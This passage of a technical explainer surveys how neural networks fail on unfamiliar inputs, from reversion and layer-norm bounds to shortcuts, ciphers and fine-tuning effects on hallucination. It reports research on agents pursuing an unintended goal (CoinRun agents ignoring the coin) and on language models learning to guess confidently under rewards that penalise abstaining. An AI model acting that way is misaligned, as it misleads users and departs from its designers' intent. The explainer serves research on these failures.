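The toy age network from the previous section can show both behaviours. Its guess is 40 plus the first feature plus a hundredth of the second, which gave 40.2 for the unfamiliar face. A face with features (60, 0), which has three times as much of the familiar feature as the face in the earlier example, gets a guess of 100. A face with features (0, 20,000) gets a guess of 240, even though the network gives the second feature very little weight. The guess stays near 40 only if the input has little component in the directions that the network amplifies and isn't too large overall.

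Rocha and colleagues distinguish the two outcomes by network type. They claim divergence only for regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation, and they contrast low-dimensional inputs with the high-dimensional ones that Kang and colleagues used. Each of these conditions is relevant, but none is enough to predict the outcome.

*Input dimension.* The theorem on confidence holds in any number of dimensions, so the difference probably comes from which inputs people try. If the input is a single number, it can vary along only one line, and the network has to use that variation to make predictions. A photograph can change in thousands of directions, and the network may respond strongly to only a few of them. Most ordinary corruptions would then weaken the signal, while an adversarial search would look for changes that don't.

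Softmax probabilities can't exceed 1, so a classifier can't produce an absurd number like an age of 240, as an unbounded regression model can. But it can still be overconfident, because the allowed range includes 100% confidence, the most extreme output a classifier has.

Adding layer normalisation to a network can limit how extreme its predictions become. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's features and divides by their standard deviation, so (1, 3) and (1,000, 3,000) both become (−1, 1) and the size of the features no longer matters. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proved that in infinitely wide, fully connected networks with ReLU-like activations, a single such layer keeps the average prediction over random starts within a finite bound, however distant the input is. Without one, some training sets lead to unbounded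 predictions.

In one set of tests, small networks learned a sine wave, a straight line and a quadratic curve. Networks without layer normalisation continued the local trend past the edge of the data. The predictions of networks with layer normalisation quickly levelled off, and the layer's position made little difference. This levelling off prevents extreme predictions, but continuing the trend would have been correct for the straight line.

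A finite bound can also be very loose. The printed formula for the bound is √(C·max|y|/λ)·N, where N is the number of training examples, max|y| is the largest label in absolute value, and C and λ depend on the network and the training inputs. This can't be right in general, because multiplying every label by 100 also multiplies the average predictions by 100, but multiplies the printed bound by only 10. A standard argument gives max|y|·√(CN/λ), which scales correctly and preserves the conclusion. With labels no larger than 1, 10,000 examples and C/λ = 100, the corrected bound would allow predictions as large as 1,000.

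The guarantee also depends on how the network was trained. Ziomek and colleagues show that some networks with layer normalisation fit the training data perfectly and still have unbounded outputs. The proof of the bound relies on gradient descent not finding those solutions.

Batch normalisation, by contrast, rescales features using statistics of the current batch during training but normally uses stored constants at test time. It is then a linear step, so the theorem of Hein and colleagues still applies to the network. Kang and colleagues saw similar trends without normalisation, so it isn't necessary for reversion.

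Rocha and colleagues also trained networks with other activation functions on x² between −3 and 3. Sigmoid units level off for large positive and negative inputs, and the sigmoid network did too, at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. If the training points were spread evenly, the OCS would be 3, the mean of x² over the training range, so the network's outputs became constant but did not revert to the OCS.

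GELU, which is common in transformers, is close to zero for large negative inputs and close to a straight line for large positive ones. In Rocha and colleagues' experiments, 14 of 15 trained GELU networks still diverged in both directions, because some units had positive input weights and others negative ones. In the other network, every input weight was positive, so the output returned to the bias when inputs were large and negative.

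### Which failure is more dangerous?

Rocha and colleagues call reversion to a constant "in some respect the more dangerous" outcome, because people are less suspicious of a plausible middling value than of one that is visibly diverging. This seems right for the age network. A person or a simple range check would catch a guess of 240, but could miss a guess of 40 for a 70-year-old because 40 is a plausible age.

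But the argument assumes that someone checks the output before it has any effect. Ziomek and colleagues give the example of a system that sets the voltages in a robot arm based on camera images, and receives images with brighter pixels than those in its training data. A voltage far outside the normal range could do damage immediately, while an average one might do very little. Which failure is worse therefore depends on whether the system reliably limits its outputs.

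In classifiers, extreme failures are often harder to spot than reversions to a constant prediction. With ten equally common classes, a network that has reverted gives each class about 10%, which is obviously an uncertain answer. An extreme failure gives one class 99.9%, which looks exactly like a correct answer to an easy question. The constant prediction is the more misleading failure when the training labels are very unequal, as with the medical classifier that reverts to "healthy". That answer would usually be right, so people might not notice for a long time that the classifier was ignoring the scans.

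### Models built to revert

Engineers can also design a model to return to a default. A Gaussian process starts with a prior, which gives a mean and a variance for the answer before training. The training data changes the prediction more when the new input is similar to the training inputs, as measured by a function called a kernel. With a common choice of kernel, similarity falls toward zero as the new input gets farther from the training inputs, so the prediction returns to the prior.

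Suppose the prior for someone's age has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 14, and the only training example is a 60-year-old. If similarity is exp(−d²/2) at distance d from that example, the prediction at distance 1 is about 52, with a standard deviation of about 11. At distance 3, the prediction is 40.2 and the standard deviation is back to about 14. The designers chose the prior that these predictions return to, whereas an ordinary network's default prediction is a by-product of training.

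Some Gaussian processes behave differently. Ziomek and colleagues explain that the average prediction of an infinitely wide trained network is the mean prediction of a Gaussian process with a particular kernel. For standard ReLU networks, that kernel grows with the magnitude of the input, so the predictions can grow too.

Hein and colleagues prove a related result for radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so the probabilities are nearly equal even if 99% of the training labels belong to one class. This default therefore differs from the OCS whenever the classes are unequal in size.

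In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) give a reason to prefer a uniform default. If we know nothing about the right answers to unfamiliar inputs and want to limit our worst-case loss, the best choice is to give every class the same probability, because a prediction that favours one class does badly when the answer is another. They acknowledge that this can be too cautious. For example, a classifier trained to recognise trucks can reasonably favour "truck" when given a pickup.

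To follow this rule, a model has to detect when an input is unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues call a model distance-aware if its uncertainty rises with the distance between an input and the training data. Gaussian processes with suitable kernels have this property, but they tend to generalise poorly on high-dimensional data such as images, because the usual kernels don't learn which differences matter. Applying a Gaussian process to a neural network's features helps, but the network may give an unfamiliar input almost the same features as a familiar one, and the Gaussian process then can't distinguish them.

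Liu and colleagues' method, SNGP, makes two changes to an ordinary network. It limits how much each hidden layer can stretch its input, which in a residual network helps to keep different inputs apart, and it replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process. In a two-dimensional example, they found that a network with only the limits on its layers was still overconfident far from the data. A network with only the Gaussian process was too, especially near a group of unfamiliar points whose features had collapsed onto those of familiar points.

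In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and Padhy (2020) tested the original version of the method on image and language tasks. It was competitive with ensembles of several networks and better than other single-network methods. It needs less computation than an ensemble at test time, since only one network processes each input. An ensemble also doesn't remove the problem in the theorem, because the average of its members is confidently wrong if they are all confidently wrong in the same way.

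Another approach is to train the network directly to be uncertain on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data, searched near each one for the version that made the network most confident, and trained the network to give every class equal probability on that version. On CIFAR-10, this reduced average confidence on adversarial noise from 100% to about 11%, and the error rate on familiar images fell slightly, from 8.87% to 8.44%. But the improvement was mostly limited to noise, and confidence on unfamiliar photographs from CIFAR-100 stayed at 76.4%. Scaling up noise could also still produce 99.9% confidence, though the median scaling factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

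Models that become uncertain far from their training data also have a drawback that better engineering may not remove. A distant input can be easy, and the data may even determine the answer. Rocha and colleagues tested this with a wave pattern that follows an exact rule. Once a model had recovered the rule, the training data determined the answers to 56.3% of the distant questions. Ensembles of networks gave confident wrong answers to these questions, while distance-based methods rated them the most uncertain. That caution was justified for a network that hadn't learned the rule, but a model that had learned it would have lost correct answers by being equally cautious.

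### When continuing the pattern is right

In some cases, a model can extrapolate correctly instead of giving a constant or extreme output. Xu and colleagues proved, again in the idealised NTK regime, that a two-layer ReLU network learns a linear function correctly everywhere if it has enough training data covering every direction from the origin. When they restricted some input features to positive values, or fixed one of them, extrapolation errors were much larger. They suggest that misleading correlations may do harm for a similar reason. For example, if camels appear only in deserts, the training data lacks some combinations of animal and background.

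Rocha and colleagues describe this as two requirements: the network must be able to represent the true function exactly, and the data must determine which function it is. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but training data that cover only three of them don't determine where the other forty-seven are.

The second requirement is hard to meet. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) considers two functions that differ on average by only ε within the training range but diverge outside it. With n noisy observations and noise of standard deviation σ, no test can identify the right function with a probability above Φ(√n·ε/2σ) in both cases, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Checking the model on held-out data from the same range doesn't remove this limit. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the limit is about 69% for 100 observations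 and close to 100% for 10,000.

However, more data don't help if the network extends the function incorrectly. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on a noise-free sine wave between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. Its average error was 155.9% of the average size of the correct values. Always predicting zero, the wave's mean over the training range, would give an error of 100%, so full reversion to the OCS would have reduced the error. When they gave the same kind of network sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x, the error fell to 0.3%. These inputs repeat with every cycle, so the test inputs now resembled the training inputs.

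More data do help for some functions. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, study a class of very smooth functions, which often arise in models of physical systems. They prove that suitable polynomials and neural networks can predict these functions beyond the training range with an error that, apart from the effect of noise, keeps shrinking as the data grow. The smoother the function, the further the predictions can extend. For one of their guaranteed rates, where the error falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, extending the range of every input by 100% instead of 10% requires the function to be about 18 times smoother by their measure.

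The guarantee covers specially constructed families of networks and assumes that one finds the best fit within the family, so it doesn't establish that ordinary training will work. But Adcock and colleagues also trained a standard network on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing. As they added data, the network's error fell both inside and outside the training distribution, but more slowly outside.

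## Simple rules that stand in for the intended one

Some failures, such as a constant or absurdly large prediction, are visible in the output itself. Others depend on which parts of the input a model uses. Suppose engineers train a network to tell camels from cows, using photographs in which every camel stands on sand and every cow on grass. If the network classifies by background, it will label a camel on grass "cow".

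The network may have relied on the background all along. In that case it learned a shortcut that nobody could have noticed before this picture, because the background and the animal always point to the same answer in the training photographs. Alternatively, the network may normally recognise the animal and have relied on the background only because this picture was too strange, which would be a fallback. The error is the same, but only the fallback involves a change of behaviour. A shortcut is therefore no evidence that models fail more simply *when they are uncertain*.

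### A test with two cues

To tell the two apart, one can vary the animal and the background independently, which gives four kinds of picture. The effect of the animal is the share of camels that the network calls "camel" minus the share of cows that it calls "camel", with sand and grass equally common in both groups. The effect of the background is the same calculation for sand and grass. One then repeats the measurements on less familiar pictures, for instance by blurring them more and more. In idealised form, the results would be:

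| | Animal, clear pictures | Background, clear pictures | Animal, blurred pictures | Background, blurred pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fallback | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reversion to a constant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test needs all four kinds of picture. If it used only camels on grass and cows on sand, a network that always answered "cow" would seem to follow the animal half the time and the background the other half. A camel on grass is also an unfamiliar combination even in a clear picture, so only the separate parts of the "familiar" inputs are familiar.

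A more serious problem is that blur may hide the animal more than the background. Suppose the network adds 4 points for a camel or subtracts 4 for a cow, adds 1 for sand or subtracts 1 for grass, and answers "camel" if the total is positive. The animal always determines the answer on clear pictures, but if blur shrinks its contribution from 4 points to 0.4, the background does instead. The results would match the fallback row exactly, although the network used the same formula throughout.

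This still counts as a fallback, since one behaviour has replaced another, but it doesn't require the network to detect its own uncertainty or switch to a different rule. Testing whether a network drops a cue it could still have used requires checking that the cue is still present in the input, for example by training a second classifier on blurred animals with the background removed.

### Networks that learn only the simplest cue

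Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to produce simple rules. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied it on artificial data, where they could control how simple each feature was. In their simplest features, one class has low values and the other has high ones, so a single threshold separates them. In a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate across five ranges of values, so separating them takes four thresholds.

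Shah and colleagues gave networks 50 features, one simple and 49 slabs, any one of which was enough to classify every example. After training, they randomised the simple feature, which broke its link with the label, and the networks did no better than guessing. Randomising all the slab features instead left performance perfect and barely changed the raw scores. The results were the same with 249 slab features. The networks could have learned the slabs, because networks of the same kind reached 100% accuracy when trained on data without the simple feature.

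The preference held even when it lowered accuracy. In another dataset, the simple feature could give the right answer for only 95% of examples, while 7-slab features could give it for all of them. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on test data.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and a 3-slab feature, which has one class at 0 and the other split between −1 and 1. Training makes the weights on the simple feature much larger than those on the slab feature, which stay close to their starting values. This may be partly because the slab feature averages 0 for both classes, so a small weight on it helps little at first, while a small weight on the simple feature helps immediately. Once the simple feature classifies every example well, little error is left to drive further learning.

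The same pattern appeared with pictures. Each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with zeros always paired with automobiles and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, even though one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

By the two-cue test, these are shortcuts. The complex features had no effect on familiar inputs, so the networks weren't using them there and then falling back to the simple one on unfamiliar inputs. The complex features also didn't take over when the simple one stopped being informative. The output showed no sign of uncertainty, since the scores stayed the same when every complex feature became random.

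The extreme result may be partly due to the data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. In ordinary photographs, cues overlap and few are perfectly predictive.

*Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026), however, describes a case from real medical images. The researchers imaged slices of prostate tissue at ten infrared wavelengths, then stained the same slices and photographed them in the usual way. Networks trained to find tumours were less accurate with the infrared images (76.4%) than with the stained ones (83.9%), although infrared carries more chemical information. The infrared images did contain the information needed, because a classifier reached 83.2% when trained on artificial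 stained images that another network had generated from them.

The infrared networks were mostly ignoring shape and texture. Oh and colleagues removed all spatial detail, leaving one averaged spectrum per image, and trained new networks on the result. Accuracy fell by more than 20 points for the stained-image networks but by less than half a point for the infrared networks. The infrared networks trained on full images did use some spatial detail, because they scored about 5 points higher on the training images than those trained on averaged spectra, but the gain did not carry over to new patients. Oh and colleagues describe the networks as "regressing" towards an analysis of the spectrum alone. The networks did less than their designers expected, but no less than they had done before, so this too is a shortcut.

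### Whether networks return to what they learned first

A network might learn a simple rule first, then a richer one, and return to the simple rule when the richer one fails. There is good evidence for this order of learning. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, found that image classifiers initially rely on simple statistics of each class, namely the mean (the class's average image) and the covariance (how pairs of pixels vary together), and use more complicated statistics only later in training.

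Belrose, Pope and colleagues tested this in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) with two interventions that resemble the two-cue test. In "grafting", they edited images of one class to match the simple statistics of another, for example by giving a bird the average colours of a truck. A network that relies on those statistics should classify the edited bird as a truck. In "deleting", they generated images that had the mean and covariance of a class but were otherwise as random as possible. A network that relies only on those statistics should classify these images as accurately as real ones.

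Early in training, networks largely passed both tests. With ten classes, one type of network assigned over 40% of the grafted images to the new class after about 1,000 of some 65,000 training steps. Early on, some networks did better on artificial images with independently chosen pixels than on real ones. Later, accuracy on the altered images fell, often below the 10% expected from guessing.

A network that recognises the original bird should have low accuracy on grafted images. The artificial images are more informative because they contain none of the richer patterns that the trained network uses. The network classified such images well earlier in training, so it should do well on them again if it returns to its early rules whenever the later ones do not apply. However, it had mostly lost that ability. The decline was small on MNIST, where the artificial digits look much like real ones.

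This is evidence against a return to early rules, at least in image classifiers and for this kind of strange input. It doesn't rule out other simple failures. For example, a network that gave every artificial image the same answer would score exactly 10%.

The Pythia language models behaved differently. In text, the equivalent simple statistics are how often each token occurs, or how often one token follows another. Belrose and colleagues generated random text that matched only these frequencies and measured how well Pythia predicted it. Its predictions improved for at most the first few hundred training steps, got worse until about step 1,000, and then improved again.

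The second improvement probably involves more than a return to an earlier rule. Late in training, the largest model's predictions of random text improved as the text went on, so it seems to have been estimating the frequencies from the preceding text. An early model's predictions are about equally good throughout. Belrose and colleagues also suggest that larger models have enough capacity to keep their early rules, while smaller ones overwrite them. If so, large language models would be more likely than the image classifiers to fall back on early rules, since a model can only fall back on a rule it still has.

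### An agent that keeps its skill

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs from left to right, avoiding enemies and obstacles, to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as competently as before.

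Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent stays capable on unfamiliar inputs but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. They contrast it with failures of capability, such as dying or getting stuck. To tell the two apart, they compare the probability of an agent's path if it were pursuing some goal with the path's probability under an arbitrary policy. In a small grid world, this gave a 0.9999 probability that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and about 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved randomly when started elsewhere. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

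In CoinRun, the agent's goal of moving right is simpler than the intended goal of reaching the coin, because it can move right without finding the coin. But its behaviour is hardly simpler, since its moves still depend on every enemy and gap in its way, and it still needs most of what it learned. Someone who expected cruder play on unfamiliar levels would have missed this failure.

Counting the coins an agent gets can also fail to reveal that it learned a different rule from the intended one. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. Langosco and colleagues similarly estimated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than this estimate implied, so the coin may have had a small influence on them.

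This is most likely a shortcut, because the agents never had to separate "reach the coin" from "move right" in training. The training levels also fit other rules, such as "reach the wall at the end", and different parts of the same agent learned different rules. Each agent had one part that picked moves and another, the "critic", that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. But when Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the part that picked moves took the agent straight through in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall.

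Knowing the training data isn't enough to predict which simple rule a model will learn. In another experiment, an agent was trained to find a yellow line in a maze, then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. That preference for colour over shape could hardly have come from the training mazes, where the target was always both yellow and a line.

More varied training helps. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, agents that had to find a piece of cheese kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese could appear in quite a large area.

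### Probable answers in language models

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token of internet text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that this training would affect the models' accuracy even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant. One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "a" becomes "n". Decoding takes the same steps whether the message is an ordinary sentence or an odd one.

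GPT-4 was nevertheless much more accurate when the correct answer was probable text:

| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Put reversed words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Decode Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

GPT-4 was also better at common tasks than at equally complex rare ones. It decoded shifts of 1 and 3 with 82% and 76% accuracy, but a shift of 2 with only 2%. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in web text, and GPT-4 scored below 3% on every other shift. It sorted words in alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and in reverse order with 32%. It sorted numbers in ascending and descending order, which are about equally common in text, with 82% and 80% accuracy.

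A language model's wrong answers tend to be more probable as text than the right ones. McCoy and colleagues took ordinary sentences, changed one word in each to an unlikely one with similar spelling, and encoded the sentences in rot-13. When asked to decode them, GPT-4 produced the likely word more often than the correct one, for instance "a bridge of their own" instead of "a bridge of their owl".

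They explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | coded text) ∝ P(coded text | answer) × P(answer)

Suppose "own" is 99 times as probable as "owl" in that sentence. If the model decodes well, the coded letters might favour "owl" by 1,000 to 1, which makes "owl" about ten times as likely as "own" overall. If it decodes poorly and the letters favour "owl" by only 10 to 1, "own" is still about ten times as likely. The less a model can get from the code, the more its answer depends on what people usually write.

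Errors on rare shifts fit this well. On rot-13, GPT-4's answers differed from the correct ones by an average of 3.4 single-character edits. On a shift of 10, the average was 68.4, and the answers were often famous sayings, including a version of "to be or not to be". Of these results, this is the closest to a fallback, since the answers depend less on the input as the task becomes less familiar. It resembles the Gaussian processes in the previous section, whose predictions return to a prior when the data provide little information.

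But a model can only fall back from a better rule if it has learned one, and GPT-4 may never have learned one for a shift of 10. If it had learned to shift letters by any number, it should have handled a shift of 2 about as well as shifts of 1 and 3. Its scores look more like those of a model that had learned a few common ciphers separately, in which case it was guessing plausible text for a cipher it had never been able to decode.

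Some of the wrong answers still partly matched the coded text. Given a shift-8 version of "But this time, there may also be another reason", GPT-4 answered "Say what you, think and then be silent". The comma is in the right place, and six of the eight words have the right number of letters. Punctuation and word lengths are visible without decoding anything, so the model may have been using these simpler cues as well as the probability of the text. One example can't establish how common this is. When decoding a shift of 2, GPT-4 sometimes wrote about decryption and code breakers, apparently because the instructions mentioned a cipher.

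### Altered versions of familiar tasks

If a model falls back on the nearest familiar rule when a task is altered, its errors should match the correct answers to the original task. McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and on multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31, which has no special use. It scored 33% on the first and 0% on the second. In their printed example of the second task, the input is 328 and the correct answer is 490.2. GPT-4 answered 457.6, which is much closer to the correct answer than to the 622.4 that the temperature formula would give. When GPT-4 was asked to join the second letters of seven words, some of its wrong answers also didn't match the first letters. On rare variants of Pig Latin, however, it sometimes gave a word the ending from a more common variant. Substituting the familiar rule explains some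 of these errors but not all.

McCoy and colleagues also discuss experiments by Wu and colleagues, who changed an assumption behind a familiar task. For example, they asked models to work out what Python code would do if Python counted list positions from one instead of zero. The models reliably did worse than on the standard version.

Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes a language model that Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained on taxi journeys in New York. It gave usable routes, but the map they reconstructed from its internal state contained flyovers and streets that don't exist. When they added closures and diversions, the model produced impossible routes. The map seems to have contained the false streets all along, so the detours exposed its flaws rather than causing the model to stop using an accurate map.

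Altered puzzles need particular care because familiar wording often hides the unfamiliar part. In the classic river puzzle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across in a boat that holds only one of them at a time, which takes seven crossings. Suppose the boat in an altered version can hold all three, and a model still gives the seven-crossing solution. If the model solves the same altered puzzle correctly with unfamiliar animals and objects, then it has the better rule, but the familiar wording stops it from applying that rule. In that case, a simple rule would have replaced a richer one because the input looked too familiar.

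### Reasoning models

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason step by step before answering. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It did almost as well on rare versions of the tasks as on common ones. For example, it scored 100% when joining first letters, compared with GPT-4's 76%, and 99.9% when joining second letters, compared with GPT-4's 3%.

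Some of these scores were too close to 100% for a difference to show, so McCoy and colleagues made two tasks harder. When all the words began with "i", o1-preview was substantially better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It decoded ciphers with shifts of 13 and 12 about equally well when the answers were highly probable, but did better on 13 when the answers were less probable.

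In some ways o1-preview is a better test of the fallback idea than GPT-4, because it could clearly decode a rare shift but still failed more often on improbable messages. But lower accuracy doesn't show that its wrong answers were more probable than the correct ones, and OpenAI hid the model's reasoning. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model may drift towards probable text as it reasons, or may favour lines of reasoning that lead to plausible answers.

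The model also tended to produce more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable. For shift ciphers and acronyms, it used far more tokens on the rare version than on the common one, though its accuracy was nearly the same on both. If "simpler" means using less computation, its behaviour on these unfamiliar tasks became more complex.

*CipherBank* (2025) classifies the errors that DeepSeek-R1, a newer reasoning model, and other models make on a range of ciphers. All the models often got names wrong and made reasoning errors on two ciphers, including Vigenère, where the shift changes from letter to letter. Names are hard to guess from context, so the errors on names may be another effect of probability. But a model that simply decoded badly would also get names wrong, because it could use context to correct ordinary words but not names.

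The o1-preview scores date from 2024 and are a poor guide to how accurately current models decode a simple cipher. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model that can run code could avoid the problem. Testing whether such a model uses a simple rule would require tasks that a few lines of code can't solve.

### How much of this is reversion?

Most of this evidence is about rules that were simple from the start. The evidence is clearest for Shah and colleagues' networks, which were tested directly for any use of the complex features. It is somewhat weaker for CoinRun, where the coin may have slightly influenced the agent. The language-model results are harder to classify, because a single process that weighs the input against what is probable could produce both the correct answers and the famous quotations.

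The full test requires measuring reliance on both cues as the inputs become steadily less familiar, and none of these experiments did that. One could run it on o1-preview's successors by encoding sentences that each contain one unlikely word, gradually making the cipher rarer, and recording whether each wrong word is the likely one or a decoding mistake. If the share of likely words among the errors rose while the model could still decode single letters correctly, that would be good evidence of a fallback. If the model lost the ability to decode letters at the same point, the simpler explanation would be that it no longer had a better rule to use.

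## Default answers when a language model lacks the knowledge

A language model asked for a fact it never learned may invent an answer or admit that it doesn't know. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that which of these it does depends on fine-tuning. After a model has learned to predict huge amounts of text (pretraining), developers fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Katie Kang also led the study of image networks that revert to a constant, and the two hypotheses are closely related.

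### One guess for all unfamiliar questions

Some fine-tuning questions are about things the model already knows. Pretraining has linked the question to the answer, and fine-tuning only has to teach the model to give it in the right form. Other questions are about people or events that the model knows nothing about. It could memorise those answers one by one, but it can also reduce its loss by learning what the answers to such questions tend to be and predicting that for all of them. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess":

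P_unf(y) = the P(y) that minimises Σ L(P(y), sᵢ), summed over unfamiliar examples only

Here sᵢ is the target answer (or the reward function) for example i, and P(y) is a distribution over answers that ignores the question. The hypothesis is that the model learns P_unf during fine-tuning and later outputs that distribution for any unfamiliar question.

The blind guess has the same formula as the optimal constant solution (OCS), except that the OCS averages over all the training data rather than only the unfamiliar examples. Suppose a model learns from 900 familiar questions with real answers and 100 unfamiliar ones with the answer "I don't know". The OCS gives "I don't know" a probability of 10%, compared with 100% for the blind guess.

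Kang and colleagues suggest that networks without pretraining revert to an average over everything because they have no earlier knowledge. The two hypotheses also seem to need different mechanisms. An image network can revert simply because the signal from its input fades, but a language model that answers most questions from knowledge and guesses blindly on the rest needs some internal signal to distinguish the two kinds of question.

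The test questions come from the same datasets as the fine-tuning questions and look just like them. They are unfamiliar only when the model lacks the knowledge to answer them. Kang and colleagues' hypothesis doesn't cover questions unlike anything in the fine-tuning data, which they say tend to produce nonsense instead.

### Changing the default by changing the labels

Most of the experiments used Llama 2 7B, a small 2023 model from Meta, and two sets of questions. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with options A to D, and TriviaQA asks for short answers to trivia questions. For each MMLU question, Kang and colleagues showed the pretrained model a few solved examples and recorded the probability it then gave to the right answer. They counted the question as unfamiliar if this probability was below about 70% (a negative logarithm above 0.36). For TriviaQA, they sampled 12 answers to each question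 and counted it as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong.

In one MMLU experiment, the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached 25% for each letter. This fits a blind guess and the optimal constant solution (OCS) equally well, since both are uniform here.

In another, the target answers to familiar questions were still spread evenly, but those to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Half the fine-tuning examples were familiar and half were not, so the two hypotheses make different predictions:

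| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCS, over all fine-tuning examples | 12.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Blind guess, over unfamiliar examples | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The predictions approached 50% B and 50% C, even on questions whose right answer was A or D. This is good evidence for the blind guess, because nothing in those questions pointed to B or C.

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the same TriviaQA questions. The first was trained on the correct answer to every question. The second was trained the same way, except that the target for every unfamiliar question was "I don't know". As questions became less familiar, the first model gave more wrong answers, while the second more often said "I don't know".

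This could be because the second model was trained on so many "I don't know" labels. To check, they trained a third model with just as many of these labels, assigned to questions at random. That model also answered "I don't know", but no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. The effect therefore depends on which questions have the label as well as how many do. In the published version of the paper, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) report similar TriviaQA results with another small model, Mistral 7B.

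The trivia results are weaker evidence that the default ignores the question. The formula describes a single distribution over answers, so a model that followed it exactly would be as likely to answer "Which river runs through…?" with a composer as with a river. In practice, the answers models make up usually fit the question. The published plots only sort answers into correct, wrong and "I don't know", so they can't show whether the wrong answers depend on the question. "I don't know" is the same answer for every question, but when a model makes up an answer, it seems to use a default *type* of answer it has learned and fill in the details from the question.

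The length of fine-tuning also matters. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reports that models learn examples containing new facts more slowly than examples that match what they already know, and that their tendency to hallucinate rises linearly as they learn the new facts. The blind guess reduces the loss on examples the model hasn't memorised, whereas this effect grows as the model memorises them. Both could be true, since a model might first learn to answer obscure questions confidently, and memorising the answers might strengthen the habit.

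Under these thresholds, a question counts as unfamiliar even when the model gives the right answer a probability of 65%, which clearly reflects some knowledge. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account describes wholly unfamiliar questions and that many real questions are partly familiar.

### When a guess pays

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, and training makes the high-reward ones more likely. The model's blind guess is then whichever response earns the highest average reward on unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues gave models +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, and varied only the reward for abstaining.

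With four equally likely options, a random guess earns on average

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75

When a model doesn't know the answer, guessing is better if abstaining earns −3, and abstaining is better if it earns 0. On unfamiliar questions, models trained with the first reward increasingly guessed, while those trained with the second increasingly abstained. Both favoured the right answer on familiar questions. The same split appeared on TriviaQA, where guesses rarely succeed. Under the first reward, even a guess with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right is better than abstaining, because it earns −2.995 on average rather than −3.

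However, the reward doesn't fully determine the default. If the right answers are spread evenly, always choosing "A" also earns −1.75 on average, so the formula predicts guessing but not which kind. The models had also learned to abstain on 50% of MMLU questions and 40% of TriviaQA questions before reinforcement learning. If they had never abstained, there would have been no abstentions for the reward to strengthen.

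*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about the tests developers use to compare models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Multiplying those scores by 5 and subtracting 3 gives +2 for a right answer and −3 for anything else, the same rewards under which Llama 2 learned to guess.

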